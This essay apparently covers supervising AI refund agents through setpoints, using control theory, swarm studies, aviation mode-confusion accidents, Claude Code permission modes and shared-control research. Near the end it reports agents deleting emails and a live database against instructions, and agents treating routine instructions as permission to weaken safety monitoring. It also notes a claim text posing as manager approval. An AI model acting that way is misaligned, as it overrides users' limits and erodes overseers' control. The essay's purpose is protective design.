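Suppose the software that adjusts the refund team's referral cutoff has a time constant of half a day. After a supervisor changes the referral share, the team needs about two days to reach the new value. A supervisor who changes the share again before then is reacting to behavior that is still changing. Waiting five days would allow for slower weeks. The supervisor also has to add the time it takes to measure the results. If they judge the new share by complaints that arrive two days later, the shortest sensible interval is four days, and a week is more comfortable.

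Each further layer multiplies the time. If a manager changes the fraud budget that the supervisor works to, then by the same rule the manager's loop should be four to ten times slower than the supervisor's. Starting from half a day, the supervisor's and manager's time constants are 2 and 8 days with a ratio of four, or 5 and 50 days with a ratio of ten. Skogestad notes that large ratios use up the available time when there are many layers. A shop that has to adapt to a new type of fraud within a week doesn't have time for three slow layers, and may do better to let the supervisor change the budget directly within agreed bounds.

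The rule comes from machines that engineers can describe with fairly simple equations. Language-model agents may not approach a new value smoothly, so the shop should measure how long they take to settle instead of assuming it.

### When waiting improves the result

Researchers studying robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbors, found another reason to wait. Leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can improve its performance, an effect they call neglect benevolence. They contrast it with neglect tolerance, a measure similar to neglect time that assumes an unattended robot's performance declines.

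In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-meter area to search for 40 targets. The main command gave the swarm a direction. Each robot misread the direction, often by more than 45 degrees, then gradually corrected itself by averaging its heading with those of its neighbors. A new command reintroduced the errors. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm performed badly.

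Each person completed three missions in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture took ten seconds to come back. The third had the same delays and a predictive display, which drew a pale shadow where each robot would be when a new command could take effect. The software calculated these positions by projecting each robot forward along its current heading at its constant speed of half a meter per second.

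| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Target-rich area covered per second | 1.47 m² | 0.98 m² | 1.24 m² |
| Direction commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found. With the predictive display, performance didn't differ significantly from performance without a delay, but the study had only 21 people, so the display may not have removed the whole effect. The averages suggest that the display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets.

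People gave fewer commands when there was a delay, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues interpret this as evidence for neglect benevolence, since longer gaps between commands gave the robots time to agree on a direction. But the swarms in the delayed missions also found fewer targets, so the experiment shows only that waiting improved connectivity. Walker and colleagues didn't test this directly by varying only the waiting time. Some people often used a second command that kept the robots evenly spaced, which covered more ground but made the swarm's direction less accurate, while others let the robots settle on a direction first. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

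In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea, proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command. The proof involves no human participants and shows that waiting can help, not that it usually does.

An example with one variable shows how this can happen. Suppose the refund agents refer 30% of cases, and the supervisor has just changed the setpoint to 10% but then decides that 20% would be better. The software closes the gap between the share of cases referred and the setpoint at a rate proportional to the gap's size, with a time constant of half a day. If the supervisor enters 20% immediately, the share takes about a day and a half to come within half a point of it, because the software slows down as it approaches the target. If the supervisor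 leaves the setpoint at 10% for just under eight hours, the share falls to 20.5%, and entering 20% then keeps it within half a point of the target.

This trick requires the supervisor to know the current share. If the report were a day old, the supervisor would enter the new setpoint long after the share had passed 20%. To avoid overcorrecting, a supervisor waits for information to arrive, but to benefit from neglect benevolence, the supervisor waits for the system to reach a better state and needs current information to tell when it has.

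People can learn this kind of timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants had to redirect a swarm from forming one shape to forming another, and get it into the new shape as soon as possible. Giving the command immediately wasn't always best. Participants learned to come close to the optimal timing, and they performed better with displays that showed the robots' progress toward agreement. A refund dashboard could similarly show whether the agents are still adjusting to the last change, for example by plotting the referral share against its setpoint hour by hour.

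A designer can also reduce the damage from badly timed or badly informed commands by limiting their influence. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulated robots choosing a site the way honeybees do. A simulated operator attracted robots to the best site without knowing about the traps around it. The traps destroyed at most 21% of the robots when the operator's influence was weak, and at least 80% when it was stronger. For setpoints, a designer could cap how far the supervisor can move a value in one step while recent changes are still taking effect. The cap delays correction when the supervisor is right and the agents are wrong, so it shouldn't apply to stopping them.

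### Predicting the effect of earlier changes

Predictive displays are older than swarm research. Sheridan describes one for remote hands that draws a stick-figure arm over the delayed video and moves it as soon as the operator uses the controls. The operator can make a longer movement before stopping to check it, which saves several cycles of moving and waiting. Sheridan (1984) reports that such a display reduced completion times by 50% to 150% with delays of one to three seconds. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the percentages are presumably relative to the shorter time.

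For refunds, the display could list changes that the complaint data don't yet reflect. Suppose the latest report shows ten excess complaints, but the supervisor raised the threshold yesterday enough to remove about seven. The display would show an expected excess of three, and the supervisor would correct only for those three. If the predictions were perfect, even K = 1 would cause no overshoot, because the supervisor would in effect be responding to current figures.

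The swarm's movement was easy to predict because its robots traveled in straight lines at a constant speed. Predicting how many customers will complain is harder, and a bad prediction can cause the overcorrection again. The shop should record each prediction and compare it with the complaints that later arrive. A predictive display also can't warn of a new type of fraud, because it extrapolates only from known changes.

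### When the harm is complete before anyone can respond

All of these methods assume there will be time for a correction. On August 1, 2012, a fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events.

Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

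The delays appeared at several points. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally didn't review such messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the system while it was trading, and one attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started making the same error.

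Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, too fast for anyone to respond even with perfect monitoring. The SEC notes that Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, so the firm knew how to build them.

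The Knight case shows what happens when a bound depends on a person reading a screen while the system acts much faster than that person can. The faulty router wasn't an AI agent, though, and Knight's staff weren't steering it by setpoints. Refund agents also spend money far more slowly.

A designer can check for this problem by multiplying how fast a failure could cause harm by the total of the four delays. If the result is more harm than the organization can tolerate, adjusting a setpoint can't protect it enough. Suppose fraudsters discover a loophole at 10 p.m., and the agents pay them $9,000 an hour. By the time a supervisor starts work at 8 a.m., the shop has lost $90,000, and changing the suspicion threshold won't recover the money.

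An automatic stop could work much sooner. If the agents normally pay out $2,500 an hour, software could halt all payments when the total for the past hour reaches $7,500. This would stop the attack after about 33 minutes, when the fraudsters had taken $5,000. The payment total is a crude measure, since it may also rise after a busy sale, but software can check it instantly. A false alarm delays payments to honest customers until someone checks, so the shop should set a limit that normal peaks rarely reach and have someone on call to restart payments.

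A stop based on a running total can't prevent harm from a single action. If one mistaken instruction would refund every buyer of a product, the money would be gone before the total triggered a stop, so a person has to approve such an instruction in advance. Holding payments for a day, so that someone can cancel them, helps only if the shop discovers the mistake within that day. The supervisor could cancel a payment if the error appeared in the next morning's report, but not if the first sign of it was an empty parcel that arrived ten days later.

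## Preventing confusion about which setpoints are in force

A supervisor can choose good values and time every change well, and still be wrong about what the agents are following. Three separate faults cause this kind of mode confusion:

- The same number means different things in different modes. For example, "5" on the refund panel could mean five dollars in one mode and five percent in another.
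- The mode changes without the supervisor's command, as when a fraud alert overnight turns every hold into a refusal.
- The panel shows a setpoint that nothing is pursuing. The referral share still reads 10%, but the software that adjusts the agents' cutoff has stopped running.

Most of the evidence about these faults comes from airline cockpits, where pilots have supervised automation by entering targets since the 1980s.

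### What pilots knew about their automation

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports three studies of the flight management system on the Boeing 737-300. A pilot enters a target, such as an altitude or speed, and selects a mode that determines how the aircraft will reach it.

The first study was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. About two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had experienced surprises may have been more likely to reply. The respondents' descriptions of incidents are more informative than the percentages. Twenty-eight concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded, and ten concerned uncertainty about which target was active.

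In one incident, a crew had programmed a descent and engaged the right mode, but the aircraft stayed level when the descent should have begun. Air traffic control had stopped their climb at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had never updated the cruising altitude in the computer. The speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked this out.

Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews during training on the aircraft. The crews quickly learned the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many couldn't explain how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

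The third study tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. All of them handled most routine tasks well, but other situations exposed gaps:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the power back up |
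| Climbing too steeply in vertical speed mode | 11 of 20 could not say what would happen (the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed) |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode | 14 of 20 knew no method or suggested at least one that wouldn't work |
| Entering a new target | 7 of 20 failed at least once to engage a mode that would pursue it |

Five of the seven pilots in the last row were trainees, so experience helped with that error. It helped less with the abandoned takeoff. When the researchers switched off a guidance signal during the final approach, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indicators had disappeared.

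The numbers come from a small group of volunteers on one type of aircraft, and in several of the tests pilots only described what they would do. A pilot who omits a step in a description might remember it when the power levers move. But the three studies used different methods and found similar problems.

Sarter and Woods (2000) argue in a later simulator study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem. The earlier report attributes it to both gaps in pilots' knowledge and displays that made the system's behavior hard to follow.

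### When one action has a second effect

A pilot can also change the mode without meaning to. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which normally changes only the target. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, and during that brief phase the same action also engaged open descent, a mode that reduces the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft was in that phase, and so had no reason to check for a mode change.

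### Air Inter 148: an angle or a speed

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The A320's autopilot could follow either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. One button switched between the two, and both targets appeared in the same window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". A small label nearby showed which mode was active.

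The crew had discussed an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The normal rate at that point was about 800 feet per minute, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by RVS, a German university research group. The aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

The investigators established that the aircraft descended abnormally fast and that the crew didn't correct it, but they didn't establish the cause. They considered it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or entered the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had failed. Confusion between the modes is a persuasive explanation because the digits match, but it remains a hypothesis.

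Other factors made any such error harder to catch. The two pilots had never flown together, communicated poorly and left out required callouts. They had changed their planned approach late and were concentrating on the aircraft's sideways position. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, partly because early versions had given many false alarms in French trials.

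The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) acknowledged the crew's lapses but concluded that no amount of training could rule out similar ones. It therefore called for an unambiguous display, and for the target value to appear on both the control panel and the pilots' main flight display. The updated control panel shows "-3300" for the vertical speed. This change doesn't prove that mode confusion caused the accident, because the investigators deliberately made some recommendations about points they couldn't confirm.

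### Asiana 214: a selected speed that nothing was holding

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilots had selected a speed of 137 knots, and the display continued to show it as the aircraft slowed to 103 knots.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how this happened. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But the crew had set the altitude target to 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, for a possible second landing attempt, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the power levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it stays connected but doesn't move the levers to control speed.

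The display showed "hold", but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. In this mode, nothing was keeping the plane at the selected speed. The autothrottle's automatic protection against low speed didn't work either, though the pilot had expected it to.

Unlike at Strasbourg, the mode change here is established. The board included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause, along with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation, weaknesses in its documentation and in the airline's training, inadequate supervision by the instructor pilot and fatigue. The display showed the actual speed throughout, so the crew could have caught the problem by watching it, even without understanding the mode.

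### Mode changes in coding agents

Software agents have modes too. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, the default for many users since August 2026, the classifier that outperformed human testers reviews those actions instead.

A user can also write an allow rule, which approves certain commands in advance. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command, until the user leaves that mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, stay in effect.

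The change is meant to stop commands from bypassing the classifier. Python commands can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a rule that allows all of them would leave little for the classifier to review. The change affects many people. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that were almost as broad.

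The user's settings file doesn't change, so someone who opens it in auto mode will see a rule that isn't in force. Leaving auto mode can be more surprising, because the old rule applies again. A user who switches to manual mode for closer control over Python commands may end up with less control, since those commands can then run without a prompt or a classifier check.

Auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This makes sense because repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some information about the user's systems, which a person can supply. But a user who has left the agent working overnight may return to find it waiting for an answer. When the user approves the action, that approval also turns auto mode back on.

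The same threshold has a different effect when Claude Code can't ask anyone. The blocked action doesn't run, and the agent carries on with other work. A developer who learned the rule at a terminal could therefore be wrong about what happens in an automated job.

The documentation includes examples of the other two faults. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but it doesn't enforce that block in sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips permission checks, so the same label gives different protection in different sessions. If a user sets auto mode as the starting mode in a project's settings file, the setting is ignored without an error. Older versions could also show the wrong mode in the mobile app, although permission prompts still followed the actual mode.

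### Standing instructions that disappear

A standing instruction given in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this", works like a setpoint with no display to check. The supervisor may assume that the instruction stays in force.

Agents can lose a limit the user stated in conversation during compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read. Claude Code's classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so it can't apply a limit if compaction has removed the message that stated it. Anthropic therefore recommends using a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed, because the software stores deny rules separately and enforces them in every mode.

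Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described a case of this in February 2026. She had told an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. The agent began deleting emails without approval, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. By her account, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction.

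In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite his repeated instructions. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but its account is weak evidence of what went wrong, so we can't tell whether it had lost the instruction or disregarded it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data in either case.

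The refund shop can reduce the risk by storing each standing instruction outside the conversation, with its start and end dates, and sending it to the agents with every claim. The payment system should enforce any instruction to freeze payments.

### Two meanings of "5"

Suppose the refund panel has a control for the size of goodwill credits. Setting it to "5" lets an agent pay up to five dollars in dollar mode, or up to 5% of the order in percent mode.

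If the average order is $100 and the agents pay the maximum, the average credit is $5 in both modes. A supervisor who watches only the daily total might never notice that the agents are in the wrong mode, even though the buyer of a $20 toaster gets $1 and the buyer of an $800 television gets $40.

A designer can start by listing every mode and everything that can change it, including timers, other software and failures. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes where possible. The simplest solution is to remove the percentage mode if the shop doesn't need it. If the shop needs both modes, four changes to the panel would help.

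The unit should be part of the value. The panel should show "$5 per customer" or "5% of the order", and the software should reject a plain "5". When the mode changes, the software should require the supervisor to enter a new value, because a number chosen in dollars is unlikely to be right as a percentage.

The panel should show the active value separately from the requested one. For example, it could read "Requested: 5% of the order. Active: $5 per customer. Next update: 10:00." Claude Code has commands for this, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to inspect the configuration in effect.

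The panel should also show what the agents are doing. A line such as "Credits today: $1 to $40, average $5" would reveal the wrong mode, while the average alone would not. The panel should also raise an alert when the agents' behavior departs from the setpoint, since the Asiana crew's display showed their actual speed and they still missed the decline.

Finally, both sides should confirm each change. The agents' software should report the value it has loaded, with an example such as "An $800 order now allows a credit of $40." This would catch a value that changes on its way from the panel to the agents. In September 1992, investigators of the Strasbourg accident learned of an A320 control unit with a fault that could corrupt a target value as it passed to the autopilot computer, although they thought such a fault was very unlikely to have caused the accident.

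When software starts a setpoint change, the supervisor should acknowledge it, but protective changes should take effect without waiting for that acknowledgment. For example, an automatic stop on payments has to work while the supervisor is asleep. Sarter and Woods also warn that requiring every person and machine to agree to every input would cancel much of the benefit of automation.

### Searching for unannounced changes

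A small state model can show whether the original panel has faults the designer overlooked. The model lists the relevant facts and the events that change them. Three facts are enough here: the unit the agents use, the unit on the panel, and whether credits are running or paused. Each has two possible values, so the model has 2³ = 8 states.

Suppose five events can occur:

| Event | Effect | Does the panel change? |
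|---|---|---|
| The supervisor presses the unit button | The panel switches between dollars and percent | Yes |
| The agents load their settings each hour | They adopt the unit on the panel | No |
| A sale begins | The sales software switches the agents to percent | No |
| The daily credit budget runs out | The agents stop paying credits | No |
| Midnight arrives | Credits resume | No |

The search starts from the normal state, in which credits are running and the panel and the agents both use dollars. It applies each event to every state it finds and records any new states, until there are no more to find. All eight states are reachable. The panel describes the agents' behavior correctly in only two of them, those in which credits are running and the panel and the agents use the same unit.

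The search then checks all 40 combinations of a state and an event for any that change what the agents do but not what the panel shows. It finds 12, including the start of the sale, when the agents switch to percent while the panel still shows dollars, and the moment the budget runs out, when the panel shows a credit that no agent will pay.

The model also shows a fault in the sale. If the sale begins at 9:15, the agents switch to percent, but at 10:00 they reload their settings and return to dollars. This cancels the sale mode after 45 minutes, even though each piece of software works as its designer intended.

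The sales software should therefore change the stored settings instead of changing the agents directly. The panel should show the requested unit, the active unit and whether credits are paused, so that each of the eight states looks different. The designer should replace the single unit button with separate dollar and percent buttons. If two managers both want percent and each presses the single button, the second press switches the unit back to dollars.

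After these changes, the designer can run the search again to confirm that no event changes the agents' behavior without changing the panel. The designer can search eight states by hand, or thousands with a short program. But if twenty agents might each have a different unit, a full model would need more than a million combinations for the units alone, so it is better to model one agent in detail and separately count how many agents have confirmed a change.

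The search covers only the events someone has listed. If the designer forgets that compaction can remove an instruction, the model won't include that transition. Logs of real mode changes can help fill such gaps.

### Making a change noticeable

Even a complete display helps only if someone notices it. Sarter and Woods suggest signaling mode changes by sound or touch, because people are often looking at something else.

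*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether feeling a machine's commands helps a person understand what it is trying to do. A person hidden from the participant played the part of the automation, moving a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets. Ten participants watched the cursor and the targets on a screen and pressed a key to indicate which target the cursor was following.

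The joystick's movements should help an observer estimate the target's position. Suppose the operator moves the joystick by u = K(r − y), where r is the position of the target, y is the position of the cursor and K is the strength of the response. An observer who knows u and K can calculate the target's position as r = y + u/K, even while the cursor is far from it. In a simulation that included a human reaction delay, using the joystick's movements reduced the typical error in estimating the target from 0.66 to 0.46.

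Each participant tried three conditions:

| What the participant had besides the screen | Time with the correct answer | Average delay in answering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Sight of a joystick moving with the operator's | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| A hand resting on the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

Touch and sight were the only two conditions with a statistically significant difference in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that touch improves accuracy over no extra information. The comparison with sight is also uneven, because participants had practiced using touch but not watching the joystick. The operator also followed the targets less accurately whenever the two joysticks were connected, which made the participants' task harder in both the touch and sight conditions.

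The result is a modest reason to doubt that another thing to look at will help. Some participants said the moving joystick distracted them, and others ignored it. The result provides little evidence about touch as a signal for refund agents, whose decisions don't correspond to hand movements.

Agents refer a case when their confidence falls below a cutoff. If they are referring 13% of cases and the software is lowering the cutoff, the setpoint must be below 13%. A panel that shows the cutoff lets the supervisor see this before the referral share falls.

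When the mode changes, the shop could play a distinct sound and keep a message on the screen until the supervisor responds. It can test this alert during an exercise in a practice copy of the system by switching the mode without warning, as Sarter and Woods did with the guidance signal, and timing how long the supervisor takes to notice.

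## Settling conflicts between a setpoint, a new instruction and the agent's judgment

Even a supervisor who knows which setpoints are in force may send an instruction that conflicts with them. The agent may also judge that neither the setpoint nor the instruction suits the case. Most experiments on arbitration, the rule for settling such conflicts, involve a person and a robot controlling the same machine at the same time. The rule in that setting is usually a weighted average of their commands.

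### Averaging the person's input and the robot's choice

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, call this rule policy blending:

action = (1 − α) × human input + α × robot's choice.

When α is 0, the person has full control, and when it is 1, the robot does. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm forward at 10 cm per second, but the robot would slow it to 4 cm per second because a glass is nearby. With α = 0.25, the arm moves at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 cm per second.

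Papers differ in whether α weights the person's input or the robot's. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) and *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) both multiply the person's input by α, so a value of 0.8 leaves the person mostly in control. The same value leaves the robot mostly in control in Dragan and Srinivasa's paper.

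Designers often raise the robot's share as it becomes more confident that it knows the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), measured confidence by distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the object the robot thinks the person wants, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 50 cm and the hand is 20 cm away, c is 0.6.

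Eight students guided a robot to the farther of two objects. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control rose with c but stopped at a maximum, so the person always kept some. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over once c passed a minimum. On hard tasks, everyone preferred the aggressive mode when the robot was heading for the right object. When it was heading for the wrong one, tasks took 30 seconds longer on average, and the aggressive mode was significantly slower than the timid one.

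The robot mistakenly headed for the closest object, which at first was not the one the person wanted. Its confidence was measured by distance, so it was high when any object was near, whether or not it was the right one.

The person's own movements are better evidence of the goal. Javdani and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

p(goal | inputs) = p(inputs | goal) × p(goal) / p(inputs).

Suppose a cup and a bottle are equally likely goals. A person who wants the cup pushes the joystick left 80% of the time, and one who wants the bottle does so 30% of the time. After one push to the left, the probability that the person wants the cup is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or 73%, and after a second push to the left it is 88%.

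The calculation has to leave out the robot's own movements. If the robot's help moves the arm toward the cup and the software counts that movement as evidence, the robot becomes more confident in its existing guess. A refund agent that infers its supervisor's wishes from past cases could make the same mistake by counting its own unreviewed decisions as the supervisor's.

### When the average is worse than either choice

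Suppose an obstacle extends 40 cm to each side of a robot's path. The person steers to pass 60 cm to the left of its center, and the robot chooses to pass 60 cm to the right. Both routes are safe. If positions to the left are negative, the blended route passes at

−60 × (1 − α) + 60 × α = 120α − 60 cm.

With α = 0.5, the robot drives into the middle of the obstacle. It hits the obstacle for every α between 1/6 and 5/6, so blending is safe only when one side has more than five-sixths of the control.

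Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves that blending is in general not optimal when there is more than one good route. A robot with nearly all the control overrides a person's safe choice, while one with almost no control gives little help. Trautman proposes that the robot consider several safe routes and favor one close to the person's. For example, it would help the person pass on the left even if it rated the right slightly better. The paper reports no experiments.

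A value of α that works in one place may also fail in another. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated an operator who pushed a robot away from an obstacle. The largest share of control the robot could have without a collision was 0.1 with the obstacle in one position and 0.6 in another.

### Better performance with less sense of control

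One alternative is switching, in which either the person or the robot has full control at any moment. This avoids unsafe averages, but the robot can still take over and pursue the wrong goal, as it did in the aggressive mode.

Another approach is to plan under uncertainty about the goal. For each possible goal, Javdani and colleagues' robot estimates the remaining cost of reaching it after a given movement. It averages these costs, weighting each by how likely the goal is, and chooses the movement with the lowest average. The robot receives the person's input before it chooses, so it plans around that input instead of averaging two separate decisions.

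A third method constrains the combined behavior. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the robot takes the action that best serves the person's apparent aim, provided that the action stays close to what the robot would do on its own. The person has more freedom in open space and less near an obstacle, where the robot's preferred direction changes sharply.

Experiments compared the second and third methods with blending:

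| Method and task | People analyzed | Performance compared with blending | Control compared with blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning under uncertainty, picking up objects | 10 | Faster, with less joystick movement | People felt less in control |
| Planning under uncertainty, spearing food | 22 | Faster, with more successful attempts | People felt less in control but liked it more |
| Constraint, moving objects in a simulation | 16 | 12.7 seconds instead of 15.2 | Movements matched people's commands more closely |

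In the first experiment, people recognized that planning under uncertainty was faster but still leaned toward blending, although the preference was not statistically significant. One said the robot felt as if it had "a mind of its own". The second task was harder because people had to turn the fork as well as position it, and they preferred the method that helped from the start. This suggests that people give up control more willingly when the machine does difficult work for them.

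Users also want the robot to pursue their own goal. Javdani and colleagues included a fully automatic condition in which the robot chose the bite of food. It was the fastest condition, but many participants complained that they couldn't choose their food. Participants tended to rank it below steering the arm without help, though the difference was not significant.

Oh and colleagues measured how far the robot's movements departed from the person's commands but didn't ask how much control people felt they had. A robot may do what a person wants and still leave them feeling that they have little control, so a designer should measure performance and felt control separately. Supervisors who feel they have lost control of refund agents may start intervening in cases that the agents handle well.

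*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still uses blending when a person corrects a robot that is learning a task. The robot's share of control depends on its confidence, how closely its choice matches the person's, and how hard the person pushes. If the robot is fully confident and its chosen direction matches the person's, a push at 20% of full strength leaves it with about 91% of the control, and a push at 80% leaves it with 0.2%. The software phases in these changes over several steps.

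A person can take over a robot by pushing harder. Repeating a written instruction more emphatically is a poor substitute for physical force, so software agents supervised in writing need an explicit command that takes precedence.

### An order of priority for the refund agents

For refund agents, even averaging amounts of money rarely helps. Suppose a person would pay a $160 claim in full and the agent would refuse it. Paying $80 gives an honest customer half of what the shop owes, and a fraudster $80 too much. The designer instead has to decide which source of direction takes precedence. A first draft for the refund team could be:

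| Priority | Source | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard limits | The payment system rejects refunds above $500 | Two authorized people together |
| 2 | Stop command | "Stop all payments" | Any supervisor can stop the agents; a named person restarts them |
| 3 | Setpoints | A ceiling of $200 | An authorized supervisor, on the panel |
| 4 | Later instructions | "Be generous to flood victims" | Any supervisor, by message |
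| 5 | The agent's judgment | Which of the remaining actions suits this claim | No one needs to; it applies only to what the other rules leave open |

For each claim, the software starts with every action the agent could take and removes those that break a hard limit, then those that a stop command forbids, then those outside the setpoints. The agent follows later instructions as far as the remaining actions allow, and uses its own judgment to choose among those that are left. No gain at a lower level can outweigh a rule at a higher one, as it could in a weighted objective.

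The rules must allow the agent to hold a claim at every level, or they could leave it with no permitted action. The stop command also needs a precise meaning. If an agent has recorded a refund but not yet sent the money, stopping instantly would leave the customer's account wrong. "Stop" could instead mean that the payment system completes or reverses the current payment and starts no others.

Setpoints rank above later instructions, even though people usually expect their latest request to count. A supervisor can change a setpoint at any time, but only on the panel, where the software checks who made the change, records it and applies it to every agent. The software does none of this for a message in a conversation.

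Setpoints can also conflict with one another. If too many large claims arrive, for example, the agents cannot stay within both the ceiling and the referral share. The ceiling should take precedence because it protects each payment, whereas the referral share only describes a batch. The agents then exceed the referral share, and the panel reports the conflict.

### Trying the order on three conflicts

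Suppose a fraud manager sets the suspicion threshold to 0.5 during a wave of false claims. An hour later, a customer service manager sets it to 0.7 to reduce complaints. Both values are setpoints, so the draft order doesn't settle the conflict. If the agent uses the latest value, the fraud manager loses the protection of the lower threshold, perhaps without noticing.

The average, 0.6, is a poor compromise. In the invented calibration test, the agents held almost as many honest claims at 0.6 as at 0.5. The customer service manager would get almost none of the improvement they wanted, and the agents would catch fewer false claims than at 0.5.

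The software also can't choose the more cautious value, because a lower threshold guards better against fraud but delays more honest customers. The order therefore needs another rule, which gives each setpoint one owner and a named deputy. If the fraud manager owns the threshold, the customer service manager's entry counts as a request. Until the owner or deputy decides, 0.5 stays in force and the panel shows both values.

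In the second conflict, the ceiling is $200 and a supervisor writes, "Be generous to flood victims." The agent finds that a flood victim deserves $240. The supervisor may have meant to raise the ceiling, or only to have the agent give victims the benefit of the doubt on smaller claims. Under the draft order, the agent can pay a $180 claim without the usual photographs, but it refers the $240 claim to a person.

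The agent can also ask once whether the supervisor wants a higher ceiling for these customers, instead of asking about every claim. If the answer is yes, the supervisor, not the agent, changes the ceiling on the panel.

This procedure is worth following even when the supervisor's wishes are fairly clear, because an agent should not be the one to decide that someone has relaxed its bounds. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. That risk is another reason to enforce the ceiling in code, which also stops a fraudster from gaining anything by writing "the manager has approved an exception" in a claim.

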